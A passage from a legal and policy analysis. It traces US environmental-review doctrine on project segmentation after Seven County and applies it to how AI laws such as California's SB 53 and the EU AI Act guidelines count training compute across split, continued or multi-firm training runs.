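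Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the other three justices, preferred a narrower ground. Railways are common carriers and can't refuse freight because it is oil, so the board could not lawfully have rejected the line because of what it would carry. Under this approach, an agency that could lawfully reject a project because of a distant effect would still have to study that effect. The majority went further and excused agencies from studying the effects of separate projects they don't regulate.

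The exclusion covers only separate projects. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, points out that a project's own effects may still count if they occur later or beyond its boundaries. The statement may therefore need to cover fumes from the railway's own trains, even far from the track, but it need not cover fumes from a refinery that receives the oil.

Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, makes the main objection to the authority limit. He argues that agencies once avoided review by dividing a project physically and can now do so through "jurisdictional segmentation". His example is Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline to carry oil from Canada's tar sands into the United States. The State Department had authority only over the border-crossing permit, but in its 2014 statement it estimated that extracting, refining and burning the oil would emit roughly 147 million metric tons of carbon dioxide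 equivalent a year or more. Under *Seven County*, it could have left out nearly all of these emissions and studied only the pipeline's construction and operation.

Paterson's objection is strongest when no US agency is responsible for the rest of the chain, as with the Canadian tar sands. If another federal agency must review the other project, that agency will at least study it, though perhaps too late to change the first decision.

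### Who draws the boundary

*Seven County* also changed how courts check an agency's work. An agency may draw a "manageable line" around the project before it, and courts should accept that line if it falls within a "broad zone of reasonableness". Kavanaugh reasoned that decisions about how far to look, and in how much detail, depend on facts and policy, which agencies understand better than judges do. He also blamed intrusive courts for years of delay and for fewer and more expensive railways, wind turbines and transmission lines. In a Cato Institute essay, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, Schiff and Yates likewise argue that lower courts had turned a procedural duty into a way to defeat projects.

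Glicksman replies that Kavanaugh offered no empirical evidence for these costs and ignored the damage that reviews had prevented. His more important point is that Congress applied NEPA to every federal agency because it expected agencies devoted to development to give the environment little weight. These agencies have a history of splitting proposals to stay below the threshold for a full statement, and Glicksman thinks they will "almost certainly" try it again now that courts must defer to the boundaries they draw around projects. The tests for connected actions are of limited use if the agency that wants to avoid the review also has the main say in applying them.

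Paterson also objects that courts may defer to an agency on a point of law if they treat whether a project lies outside its authority as purely a question of fact. An agency can't decide that without interpreting the statute that gives it authority, and in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading.

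Under the majority's one exception, some projects may be so "interrelated and close in time and place" that they form a single project within the agency's authority. Kavanaugh's example was a housing development and a ski resort built side by side at the same time. Even then, a court must defer to any reasonable and manageable boundary.

Legal Planet's *Implications of the Seven County Decision* (2025) argues that federal oil leasing should still fall within the exception. Drilling depends on the lease, takes place on the leased land, and needs permits from the same agency that issued the lease or from one working with it. After selling a lease, the government also can't easily stop the drilling without paying heavily. The Idaho logging road in *Thomas v. Peterson* would probably qualify too, since the Forest Service controlled both the road and the timber sales and was planning them at about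 the same time.

### Two gas pipelines

The D.C. Circuit applied *Seven County* to two FERC approvals within about four months. The first concerned the Saguaro pipeline, which ONEOK planned to build across about 155 miles of West Texas to the Mexican border. There it would join a Mexican pipeline leading to an export terminal. FERC reviewed only the last 1,000 feet, at the border crossing. It wrote an environmental assessment of that stretch, found little impact, and did not prepare a full environmental impact statement.

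Judge Walker (2025), in *Sierra Club and Public Citizen v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, upheld the approval for a unanimous panel on 1 August. He agreed with the challengers that FERC had the power to regulate the whole Texas line because the line's purpose was export. But FERC could also leave the line to state regulators, as it had done with such lines for decades. It cited earlier decisions in which it had regulated between 703 and 1,400 feet of a border-crossing pipeline. Walker concluded that because FERC had reasonably declined authority over the remaining 155 miles, they were not part of a single project within its authority.

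This goes further than the Utah railway case, where the board had never had any power over oil wells. FERC could have regulated the rest of the pipeline but chose not to, which narrowed its environmental review. Its long and consistent practice suggests it did not adopt the 1,000-foot line to avoid reviewing this pipeline. Still, the same reasoning could help an agency that gave up authority partly to shorten its reviews.

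The challengers also accused the company of planning to evade review by building the pipeline to carry only Texan gas and then adding gas from other states. A pipeline that carries only Texan gas doesn't need the FERC licence that interstate pipelines need, and the company could later get permission to carry gas from other states without that licence. The company and its Mexican partner called it "commonplace" to start with in-state gas and switch later. Walker thought nobody could yet know what this pipeline would carry, said the company was entitled to keep its options open, and did not decide the question of evasion. If the challengers turn out to be right, they can go back to FERC, but the pipeline will already have been built.

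The second case directly concerned the connected-actions rule. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power producer, had decided to replace a coal-fired unit at its Cumberland plant with a gas turbine. Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company planned a 32-mile pipeline to supply the turbine, and the TVA agreed to buy all of the pipeline's capacity for 20 years. FERC assumed that another pipeline could supply the turbine if this one was not built. But the pipeline had no other customer, so it appeared to be connected to the turbine under the old regulation, which covered actions that would not go ahead without another.

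On 30 September 2025, in *Sierra Club and Appalachian Voices v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Walker (2025) held that the projects were not connected actions because FERC has no authority over power plants. Walker reasoned that a regulation implementing the act must have the same limit that *Seven County* had found in the act itself. The Yale Journal on Regulation describes this as extending the Supreme Court's rule from the statute to the regulations. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit had already accepted that the Army Corps of Engineers did not have to study a conversion to liquefied natural gas as a connected action, because the Corps has no authority over gas terminals.

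Judge Gregory Katsas joined this part of the opinion but Judge Cornelia Pillard did not, which the National Law Review takes as a possible sign that the court's judges still disagree. All three accepted a second reason for the result, that any error was harmless because the TVA had studied the plant and the pipeline together in its own 1,662-page statement and the Sierra Club had not identified any information that a joint statement would add. That reason would not help an agency if nobody had studied the two projects together.

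Legal Planet's *NEPA Update* (2025) criticises the order of Walker's argument. If gas pipeline law requires FERC to accept the TVA's choice of gas, FERC had no use for a study of the alternatives, and Sotomayor's narrower reasoning would have been enough. Walker instead began with the limits of NEPA review and assumed they also applied to the pipeline law.

### How often agencies win

*Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, counts 32 NEPA decisions by federal appeals courts in 2025. Four involved a claim that the agency had segmented a project by leaving out connected actions, and the agencies won all four.

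| Case | What the challengers wanted the agency to include | Why the court refused |
|---|---|---|
| *Okeelanta v. Army Corps of Engineers* (Eleventh Circuit) | Wider activities in the region | The Corps could focus on the effects of the project it was permitting |
| Saguaro pipeline (D.C. Circuit) | The rest of the pipeline in Texas | FERC was not the agency authorising it |
| TVA pipeline (D.C. Circuit) | The gas-fired power plant | FERC has no authority over power plants |
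| *Gas Transmission Northwest v. FERC* (Fifth Circuit) | Replacement compressors on the pipeline | FERC reasonably treated them as separate projects |

Four cases are too few to show much. Agencies won outright in about 71 percent of all the NEPA cases that Danko and colleagues scored, and at that rate they would win four in a row about a quarter of the time. *Okeelanta* also came before *Seven County*. The courts' reasoning is more informative than who won. The two D.C. Circuit cases depended on FERC's authority, but in *Gas Transmission Northwest* FERC had approved both the compressors and the pipeline expansion. The Fifth Circuit still accepted FERC's decision to treat them separately, so a company may benefit from deference even when a single regulator oversees all of its projects.

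Rulings from the following months fit this pattern. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reviewed 44 decisions by trial and appeals courts and found that agencies had won more than 80 percent of them. In some, the agency had never explained how it set the limits of its review, and the court inferred those limits and deferred to them. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, lawyers at Latham & Watkins, report that in 2026 the Ninth Circuit allowed the Forest Service to leave a separate housing development out of its review of a mine.

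Challengers have done better with arguments about cumulative effects. Shortly before *Seven County*, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a plan to thin and log part of a forest in Washington State. After a wildfire in 2021, the Forest Service had cut the project's area by 69 percent and created a second project for the burnt land. The court did not make the agency restart public consultation, but it did require a study of the two projects' combined effects because the second was reasonably foreseeable. WilmerHale still considers cumulative effects a weak point for agencies, particularly when they leave out obviously adjacent projects.

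Even a successful challenge may not stop a project. Since *Seven County*, courts have tended to send a faulty review back for more work while leaving the approval in force. WilmerHale tells developers that starting construction can strengthen the case for keeping the approval, which gives them a reason to build before a court rules.

### After the regulations

The Council on Environmental Quality's power to issue binding regulations rested on a 1977 order by President Carter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The council then rescinded all its NEPA regulations, effective 11 April, and confirmed this in a final rule in January 2026. The rescission removed the government-wide rule on connected actions and the ban on breaking an action into small parts. It also ended the express duty to count the effects of other projects "regardless of what agency" or person was responsible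 for them.

The act itself is still in force and still requires impact statements, which must cover an action's reasonably foreseeable effects. But the section that requires them does not use the term "cumulative effects", as the council noted in a February 2025 memorandum to agencies. In 2023, Congress wrote some of the old regulations' procedures into the act and left others out.

The San Antonio highway decision and *Kleppe* predate the 1978 regulations and rest on the act itself, so an agency may still have to consider related proposals together if they are pending at the same time. *Thomas v. Peterson* is more open to challenge because the court relied on the regulations' definition of connected actions. Its point that a finished road creates pressure to approve the logging would make as much sense under the act alone, but a court would now weigh it against *Seven County*'s instruction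 to defer to agencies.

Otherwise, the rules depend on each agency's own procedures. An agency can keep a connected-actions rule, but no government-wide regulation requires it to. According to WilmerHale, many of the new procedures have dropped the separate analysis of cumulative effects. Paterson fears a race to the bottom, in which agencies define their responsibilities as narrowly as they can.

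The old regulations still matter for approvals that agencies gave while they were in force. FERC approved the TVA pipeline in January 2024, and both sides agreed that the regulations of that time applied. Most rulings up to mid-2026 concern reviews done under the old regulations. In a challenge to a newer review, opponents of a divided project will have to show that the agency broke its own procedures or that the boundary it set was unreasonable under the act.

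## What would count as one project in AI development

The doctrine against segmentation has weakened because the White House withdrew the regulations behind it and the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies. A legislature could still write similar tests into a new AI law. But those tests may not fit training runs, because judges developed them for roads, mines and pipelines.

### Impact statements for AI

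Scholars have borrowed from NEPA for AI before, though mainly the impact statement. Selbst (2017), in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, proposed that police departments write an "algorithmic impact statement" before they adopt software that predicts crime. NEPA regulations then listed six requirements for an impact statement, and Selbst found that five carried over directly, including the duty to consider doing nothing. The statement had to come before adoption because once a department has spent money on a system, it will consider how to go ahead but no longer whether to. The Ninth Circuit had the same worry about the logging road in Idaho. Selbst also noted a common criticism of NEPA, that agencies can too easily avoid writing a full statement.

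Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*, proposed a similar framework for all public agencies that use automated decisions. Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) sorts the proposals into three groups: those based on NEPA, those based on European data protection law, and a Canadian questionnaire of about 60 questions. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) also takes the environmental impact statement as a model, but argues that documents about AI must change as the system does. Further training would then reopen the document, which would ease the segmentation problem, but only for models that already had a document.

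These proposals mostly cover what a statement should contain, who should write it and when. Little work seems to apply the segmentation doctrine itself to AI models. Other writing on NEPA and AI addresses different questions. Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, considers whether impact statements that agencies prepare with AI will survive in court, and Green Tape's *So you want to ignore an environmental law* argues that a government "Manhattan Project" for AI would itself need environmental review.

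The closest work, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), describes how developers could use further training or distillation to stay below a compute threshold. Its analysis is based on the technology and the wording of AI laws. Applying the NEPA tests to training runs is therefore an inference from the court cases and research on thresholds, not an account of existing law.

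### The argument for carrying the doctrine over

The argument has three premises:

1. Review fails if the developer chooses the unit of review.
2. Parts that depend on each other form one undertaking.
3. Successive training runs on the same weights depend on each other.

If all three are true, a regulator should review successive runs together.

Ireland's forestry rules illustrate the first premise, since a planter who chose the size of each application could also choose whether anyone would assess it. Some proposals for stricter AI laws leave developers a similar choice, because they regulate individual training runs as the developer plans them. *Certified Safe* (2024), which models its scheme on the licensing of aircraft types, would require a developer to get authorization before training any model with a planned amount of compute above the threshold. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation,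 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes starting with advance notice of the largest runs, then adding risk assessments and perhaps prior approval. He considers it an advantage that smaller runs would avoid most of the burden.

A developer who splits a training run in two uses the same total compute and gets an equally capable model. Splitting therefore avoids the obstacle described in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which argues that a threshold is hard to circumvent because using less compute generally produces a weaker model. *The Closing Window* (2026) requires that the models people can train below any training threshold remain harmless. That condition would fail if a law measured each run separately, because a developer could build a model of any size in small enough steps.

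The second premise is the core of the NEPA doctrine, and the best reason for it is that early spending creates pressure to approve later stages. The same pressure exists in AI. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training a model with 10^26 FLOP costs around $100 million. By the time a regulator saw the second half of such a run, the developer would already have spent about $50 million and would have a strong reason to finish.

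The third premise is the weakest, because the second run needs the weights from the first but the first doesn't need the second. This one-way dependence was enough under the 1978 regulations, which treated an action as connected if it could not proceed unless another came before it. It would not be enough under the looser of the two tests in the Nevada mines case, because the first run could reasonably have gone ahead alone. By the time of the second run, the weights may also be more like Newmont's mill, an existing facility that the new project uses, than like part of a pending proposal. The premise is safer if limited to successive runs that the developer planned together.

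In one respect, the case for counting related work as a single project is stronger in AI development than in environmental review. A model trained from old weights starts with the abilities that the earlier training produced, whereas a mine that sends its ore to an old mill doesn't absorb the mill's pollution. How dangerous the model is therefore depends on all of its training, even if the law would treat that training as several projects.

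### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases show where the NEPA tests work and where they don't. The threshold in each is 10^26 FLOP.

| Case | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| A | First half of one planned run, 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Second half of the same run, 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| B | A model that its developer trains with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and releases | Further training by the same developer a year later, 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
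| C | A large model that its developer trains with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and never releases | A small model that the developer distills from it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and releases |
| D | A model that one firm trains with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes with its weights | Further training by an unrelated firm, 4 × 10^25 FLOP |

Case A is the easiest. Developers plan compute in advance, so a budget or chip reservation covering both halves would show that the second half was already a proposal and not just something the developer contemplated. The Court decided *Kleppe* on that distinction.

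The model's size may also be evidence of the plan. Scaling laws, which relate performance to training resources, indicate the best combination of parameters and data for a given amount of compute. If a network is much too large for 6 × 10^25 FLOP, its developer probably meant to continue training it. The halfway model would work, and the developer might sell access to it, but that may not prove independent utility. Tennessee Gas had customers for each of its pipeline projects, and the D.C. Circuit did not accept that as proof. Under the highway test, the first half must be a reasonable use of money even if the second never happens. A developer who wanted only a half-size run would probably have designed a different model, so the two halves are one project.

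A developer could also split a run between several cloud companies working at the same time, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls "compute structuring". The pieces have to exchange updates throughout, so none of them could produce the finished model alone. They are therefore even more clearly one project than two halves run in succession, but a regulator may have trouble finding them. Each cloud company sees only its own share, and the exchanges can be infrequent. The computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that cloud companies should share information about such work while protecting customers' privacy.

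In case B, the first model clearly has independent utility, because customers used it for a year. The developer no doubt expected to improve it, but under *Kleppe* a vague expectation is not a proposal. The D.C. Circuit thought a gap of ten years would have helped Tennessee Gas, and a year is a long time in the commercial life of an AI model. Under the NEPA tests, the original and later training would therefore be two projects, unless records showed that the developer had already arranged the second run when it released the first model.

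Yet case B is close to the first loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos describe. A developer wants to improve on a model that is below the threshold. Training a new model from scratch would cross the threshold, so the developer trains the old one further and gets similar abilities without review. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that the law should treat equally capable models equally, however they were made. That is a good argument for counting both runs, but it depends on what the finished model can do, whereas the NEPA tests depend on how the two runs are related.

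The *Kleppe* limit would prevent a regulator from demanding a review of the whole series before the first run, when nobody has proposed the second, but a law could still add the compute already in the weights when the second run begins. FERC similarly had to consider a pipeline project already under construction when it reviewed the next one.

Case C falls outside the third premise because the small model shares no weights with the large one. The two can still count as one project under the NEPA tests. The small model could not exist in the same form without the large model's outputs. If the developer built the large model only to teach the small one, the large model has no independent utility, much as the Idaho road had no purpose without the timber. If the developer also uses the large model for its own research or programming, the large model does have independent utility, and the case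 for treating the two as one project is weaker. Developers could often make that defence, since they find many internal uses for their best models.

Pistillo and Villalobos call the unreleased teacher an "Incognito" model. In case C it is over the threshold by itself, so the developer could avoid review only if the law ignored unreleased models or the regulator failed to find this one. Pistillo and Villalobos think much would depend on how thoroughly regulators verify reported compute and whether they look for models kept in-house. Regulators could find that the two models are one project and still not know how much of the teacher's compute to count toward the student. They can review both models together without assuming that the student learned everything the teacher could do.

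Case D involves the same amounts of compute as case B, but the second run belongs to another firm. Separate ownership doesn't rule out a connection under NEPA. The TVA's gas turbine and the pipeline that supplied it had different owners but still appeared to meet the old definition of connected actions. But the first firm released a useful model with no particular successor in mind. It may have hoped that others would build on its weights, but it had not proposed any further work. Under *Seven County*, a court would almost certainly call the second firm's work a separate project.

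NEPA's rules on cumulative effects suit cases B and D better than its rules on connected actions do. The cumulative-effects rules also covered the effects of unrelated projects, so the AI equivalent would be to count all the training behind a set of weights. This would be easier than the environmental version in one way, because compute from different runs can be added up in a single unit, while dust, sludge and lost forest have no common unit. But the second firm in case D would need to know how much compute the first had used, and firms don't always publish that.

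### Three objections

One objection is that almost every checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, is useful by itself. Unlike a half-built bridge, a half-trained language model can answer questions and write code. A developer could release a better version every three months, sell each one at a profit, and point to the sales as proof of independent utility.

Usefulness alone was never the test of a separate project for roads or pipelines, and that is enough to answer case A. It doesn't answer the case of a developer who decides on each new version only after seeing how the last one sold, because each version then really is worth making without the next.

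The objection succeeds for that kind of development. Independent utility helps distinguish an artificial division from a natural one, and it lets useful projects proceed without waiting for others that may never happen. A compute threshold is meant instead to identify models that may be dangerous, so a model that reaches 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP through six profitable releases deserves the same attention as one that gets there in a single run.

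If a law drops the independent utility test and counts everything, a whole lineage of models could become one project, because most new models descend from older ones. Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face at the end of 2024. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Without a rule for where to stop counting, a student who spent a few dollars adapting a model that was already over the threshold could have the same duties as the company that built it.

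Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only once it exceeded 15 percent of the compute used to train the original model, whether in one run or in several. They base this figure on their estimate that it takes about 14.4 percent more compute to measurably improve a model's predictions. They want to separate ordinary fine-tuning from "disguised model retraining". Individuals and small laboratories could not afford to add 15 percent to the compute of a very large model, so their fine-tuning of such models would not count. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that small amounts of fine-tuning can occasionally add significant abilities, so some important changes would go uncounted.

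A law could also limit the count by time, as Ireland's three-year rule for forests did, or by developer, but developers could plan around either limit. Suppose three firms in turn each add 10 percent to the compute in a model that starts at 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The total reaches about 1.06 × 10^26, but a rule that applied the 15 percent test to each firm separately would count none of the additions. Such a rule would still make evasion harder, because an evader would need two cooperative partners, but the legislature has to decide which chains of additions it is willing to miss.

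The remaining objection is that NEPA binds federal agencies, not private companies. But Selbst points out that courts have for decades applied it to private projects that need federal money or a federal permit. The Newmont and Tennessee Gas projects, for example, both belonged to private companies.

This reply doesn't fully apply to AI, because the permit let an agency decide what the project was before the company built it. The AI laws now in force don't require a permit. A developer decides for itself whether two runs count as one, and the regulator may learn of the decision much later or not at all. An approval scheme like the one in *Certified Safe* would let a regulator decide what counts as one project before the developer builds it.

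Rules for private developers also have to be more precise than rules for agencies. *What Are You Looking At?*, a guide to the scope of NEPA reviews, says that no clear rule on scope applies in every circumstance. Agencies can work without one because an agency that draws the wrong boundary usually just has to redo the study. A private developer that draws the wrong boundary around its model could be fined, so it can fairly expect to know the rule beforehand. This is a strong reason to turn the doctrine into fixed aggregation rules for AI, with numbers and dates, and to let a regulator combine projects that the numbers miss, but only from the date of its decision.

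Critics of *Seven County* worry that courts now defer to agencies that want their projects built. Courts would have less reason to distrust a project boundary drawn by an AI regulator, because the regulator would have no model of its own to build. Deferring to the developer's own boundary, however, would defeat the purpose of the rule.

### Whether purpose should matter

Neither the D.C. Circuit in the Tennessee Gas case nor the CJEU in the Irish case required proof that anyone had meant to avoid review.

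The US banking rule against splitting transactions instead depends on intent. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, and some customers break up a large sum to avoid the report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 U.S.C. 5324) makes this illegal only if the customer acts "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. According to FindLaw's copy of the section, the penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

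Prosecutors do not have to prove that the customer knew structuring was a crime. The Supreme Court required proof of this in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), but Congress changed the law later that year. Since then, proof that the customer intended to evade the reports has been enough, according to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*.

Purpose matters for bank deposits because only purpose distinguishes illegal splitting from innocent deposits. A restaurant that deposits $9,000 every Friday may simply be earning $9,000 a week. But the law also requires banks to add together the cash transactions they know one person made on the same business day, whatever their purpose.

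A purpose test is less necessary for AI, at least for deciding when to review a model. Two runs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP on the same weights produce the same model, with the same dangers, whether the developer split the training to avoid the law, to fix a fault or to wait for more chips. A purpose test would also require the regulator to prove the developer's intent before it could review the model, and the evidence would usually be in the developer's own files.

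A test based on intent could also wrongly catch a developer who deliberately stays below the threshold by training a model that really is smaller. The law has no reason to punish that unless the smaller model is also dangerous, in which case the problem is the threshold.

Purpose is more useful for setting penalties. A developer that misjudges a complicated aggregation rule should have to complete the review it missed, but one that splits a run to escape the rule deserves a heavier penalty. A ban on deliberate splitting would also cover arrangements that the drafters of fixed rules did not foresee, such as two firms that pretend to be unrelated to turn case A into case D. Internal plans could show that the splitting was deliberate, as the Forest Service's own files did in Idaho. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mentions monitoring compute use below the threshold for signs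 of structuring or outsourcing, which is one way to gather such evidence.

None of the works discussed here reports a developer that split a training run, or kept one below a threshold, to avoid review. Pistillo and Villalobos treat evasion as a possibility. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* finds that newer training methods make parallel structuring much more feasible, but its authors are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that developers aren't doing it. The state laws with a 10^26 threshold are at most a year old, their duties are light enough that few developers would rearrange a training run to escape them, and the compute figures that might reveal a split are not public for many models.

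## Continued training and chains of runs below a threshold

Splitting a training run keeps a developer below a threshold only if the law ignores the compute used to produce the weights that the later run starts from. California and the EU now count that compute when one developer does all the training. Their rules are much weaker when a second firm takes over the weights.

### Ways to inherit weights

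The simplest way to build on an old model is to keep training it. In continued pretraining and fine-tuning, the developer trains the network on more data without changing its size. Under the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, compute (C) grows in proportion to data (D) when the number of parameters (P) is fixed. Training a model on 12 trillion tokens and later on 4 trillion more therefore raises its total compute by a third.

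Merging combines two or more trained models into one, for example by averaging each weight in one model with the corresponding weight in another. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, makes two copies, trains each on different data with a further 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and then averages their weights. Each copy took 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, including the base model's training, but the merged model took 1.1 × 10^26 in total. Averaging takes almost no compute, so counting only the final step would leave out nearly all of that total. The split is also hard to notice because the copies can train on separate clusters that exchange nothing until the end.

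A developer can also enlarge a trained model by building a bigger network around it. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, developers either derive the new neurons from the existing ones or add fresh parameters separately. The bigger network learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained.

Enlarging a model partway through training complicates the arithmetic because the number of parameters changes. For example, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer then doubles the parameters and trains on 15 trillion more tokens, the second stage uses 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 4.8 × 10^25. Applying the formula to the finished model's 400 billion parameters and all 25 trillion tokens would give 6 × 10^25, which is too high.

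### From Executive Order 14110 to SB 53

Executive Order 14110, since revoked, applied to any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations and had no provision on later training. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether a developer could train a model below the threshold and then pass the threshold in a second run without reporting anything. The Secretary of Commerce could have settled this when defining the technical conditions for reporting, but had not done so when they wrote. They knew of no model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at the time, so the gap probably had no practical effect.

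The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed in September 2024, addressed later training. It defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, and the firm that did the fine-tuning would have had a developer's duties. Smaller changes would generally have produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to keep derivatives from posing unreasonable risks.

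The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or a derivative of one, so further training of a model below 10^26 FLOP was not fine-tuning. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then trained it again with the same amount. The state might have argued that this was one model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, but Pistillo and Villalobos think the bill would not have counted the later training. If they are right, the bill limited further training only for models already under its safety rules.

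The dollar figures would also have caused problems. The two conditions roughly coincided at first, by Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate of training costs. As computing became cheaper, models above the compute limit would have fallen below the dollar limit, and the bill would no longer have covered them. A state agency could have changed the compute figures from 2027, but the dollar figures could only have risen with inflation.

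SB 1047 guarded against one form of evasion by defining a "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert". The state could therefore have treated two firms that secretly shared a training run as one developer.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a simpler rule. The compute that counts toward its 10^26 threshold covers the model's original training run as well as later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The clause appears in AGORA's copy of the statute, and the California Department of Technology, which reviews the law's definitions, has the same text on its website.

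Unlike SB 1047, this rule applies whatever the size of the starting model. It also has no time limit. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, sells it for a year and then trains it further with 4 × 10^25, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the law applies, even though NEPA's tests would probably have treated the two runs as separate projects.

If a company plans two runs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP on the same weights, the law covers the company from the start of the first run, because intended compute counts too. The state would need evidence of the plan, however.

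The clause doesn't make clear whether all fine-tuning counts. "Material" may describe only the "other" modifications, in which case all fine-tuning counts, or it may imply that minor fine-tuning does not count. Merging fits awkwardly because the clause mentions a single original training run, and a merged model can have several. Enlarging a model fits better, since adding parameters and training them is clearly a material modification.

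The more serious gap arises when different firms train the same model. Most duties under SB 53 fall on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of compute to train the model. Suppose one firm publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated firm trains it further with 4 × 10^25. The finished model appears to be a frontier model, but neither firm has used 10^26 operations, so apparently neither is a frontier developer. The state could reply that the counting clause includes the original run, whoever carried it out, but that reading is hard to reconcile with a definition based on what "the person has used".

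The same definition protects people who make small changes to large models, since they use very little compute themselves. California thus avoids regulating every model derived from a large one, but a chain of unrelated firms can together pass the threshold without any of them having to report it.

By 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It has to consider how early and how easily developers can tell whether the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check this. Counting other firms' training would make coverage harder to determine and check unless developers published how much compute they used.

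### One lifecycle in the EU

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the "cumulative" compute used to train a model. Before the European Commission issued its guidelines in July 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos thought cumulative compute probably included fine-tuning but could not tell whether all fine-tuning counted. Under the guidelines, a provider (the company that develops a model and places it on the market) should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This always includes compute that directly changes the weights. The provider may leave out compute used to evaluate the model or to run experiments that only informed its staff.

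A model has a single lifecycle, which begins when the large pretraining run starts and includes everything the provider does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, even after release. The law firm Orrick concludes in *EU Commission* (2025) that a provider's own further training never creates a new model.

The European Commission also requires a provider that merges or averages existing weights, or starts a new model from them, to count the compute used to train those weights. The lifecycle rule alone might have let a company restart the count at zero by claiming that its second run was so large that it began a new model. Under this requirement, the old compute still counts if the new model started from the old weights. It also counts if the company calls the first half of a run an experiment but goes on to use the resulting weights.

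The provider's estimate before the large pretraining run has to include later stages of training. The AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), had called only for an estimate of pretraining compute at that point. (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models.) If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider should still monitor its actual and expected compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle" under the final guidelines. It then has two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that the total has passed or will pass the threshold. A company that trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and plans to add 4 × 10^24 a year later therefore can't stay below the threshold by separating the runs.

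It might have a better argument in the AI Act's preamble, which describes cumulative compute as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment". On a literal reading, training after release would not count. The guidelines conflict with that reading because they extend the monitoring past release. However, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes them as non-binding, although they will guide enforcement. Only the CJEU can settle what the act means.

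The guidelines also leave it unclear how to count compute for several versions of one model. Suppose a provider trains a base model with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses another 10^24 FLOP each to make a medical version and a programming version. If all this training counts toward one model, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and the provider must notify the Commission. If each version counts only the base model's compute and its own additional training, each totals 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the provider need not notify.

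Separate totals seem more sensible, because no single set of weights has benefited from all three runs. If the provider merged the two versions, the merged model would have benefited from all three, and its total would be 1.05 × 10^25, with the base counted once. Adding the two versions' totals would give 1.9 × 10^25 because it would count the base twice.

### The one-third rule for other firms

Different rules apply when a firm modifies another company's model and is not acting on that company's behalf. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the firm becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat the use of more than a third as much compute as the original training as an indication of such a change.

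The Commission made this limit relative so that it would treat models of different sizes alike, since training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. If the number of parameters is unchanged, a firm in effect exceeds the limit when it uses more than a third as much data as the original developer.

The rule leaves a gap just above the threshold. Suppose firm A trains a model with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights. Firm B, unconnected to A, trains it further with 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases the result. The total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold. Firm A never passed the threshold, and B's work is not part of the lifecycle of A's model. Firm B used 32 percent as much compute as A, so by the numerical test it isn't a provider and has no duty to notify. Apparently neither firm has to tell the Commission about a model that would have required notification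 if either had done all the training.

The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that taking a model past 10^25 significantly changes its systemic risk, which would make B a provider whatever the percentage. The rule on inherited weights supports that argument, since the finished model's cumulative compute includes A's training. The Commission could also designate the model itself. But B could reasonably point out that it had stayed below the published figure.

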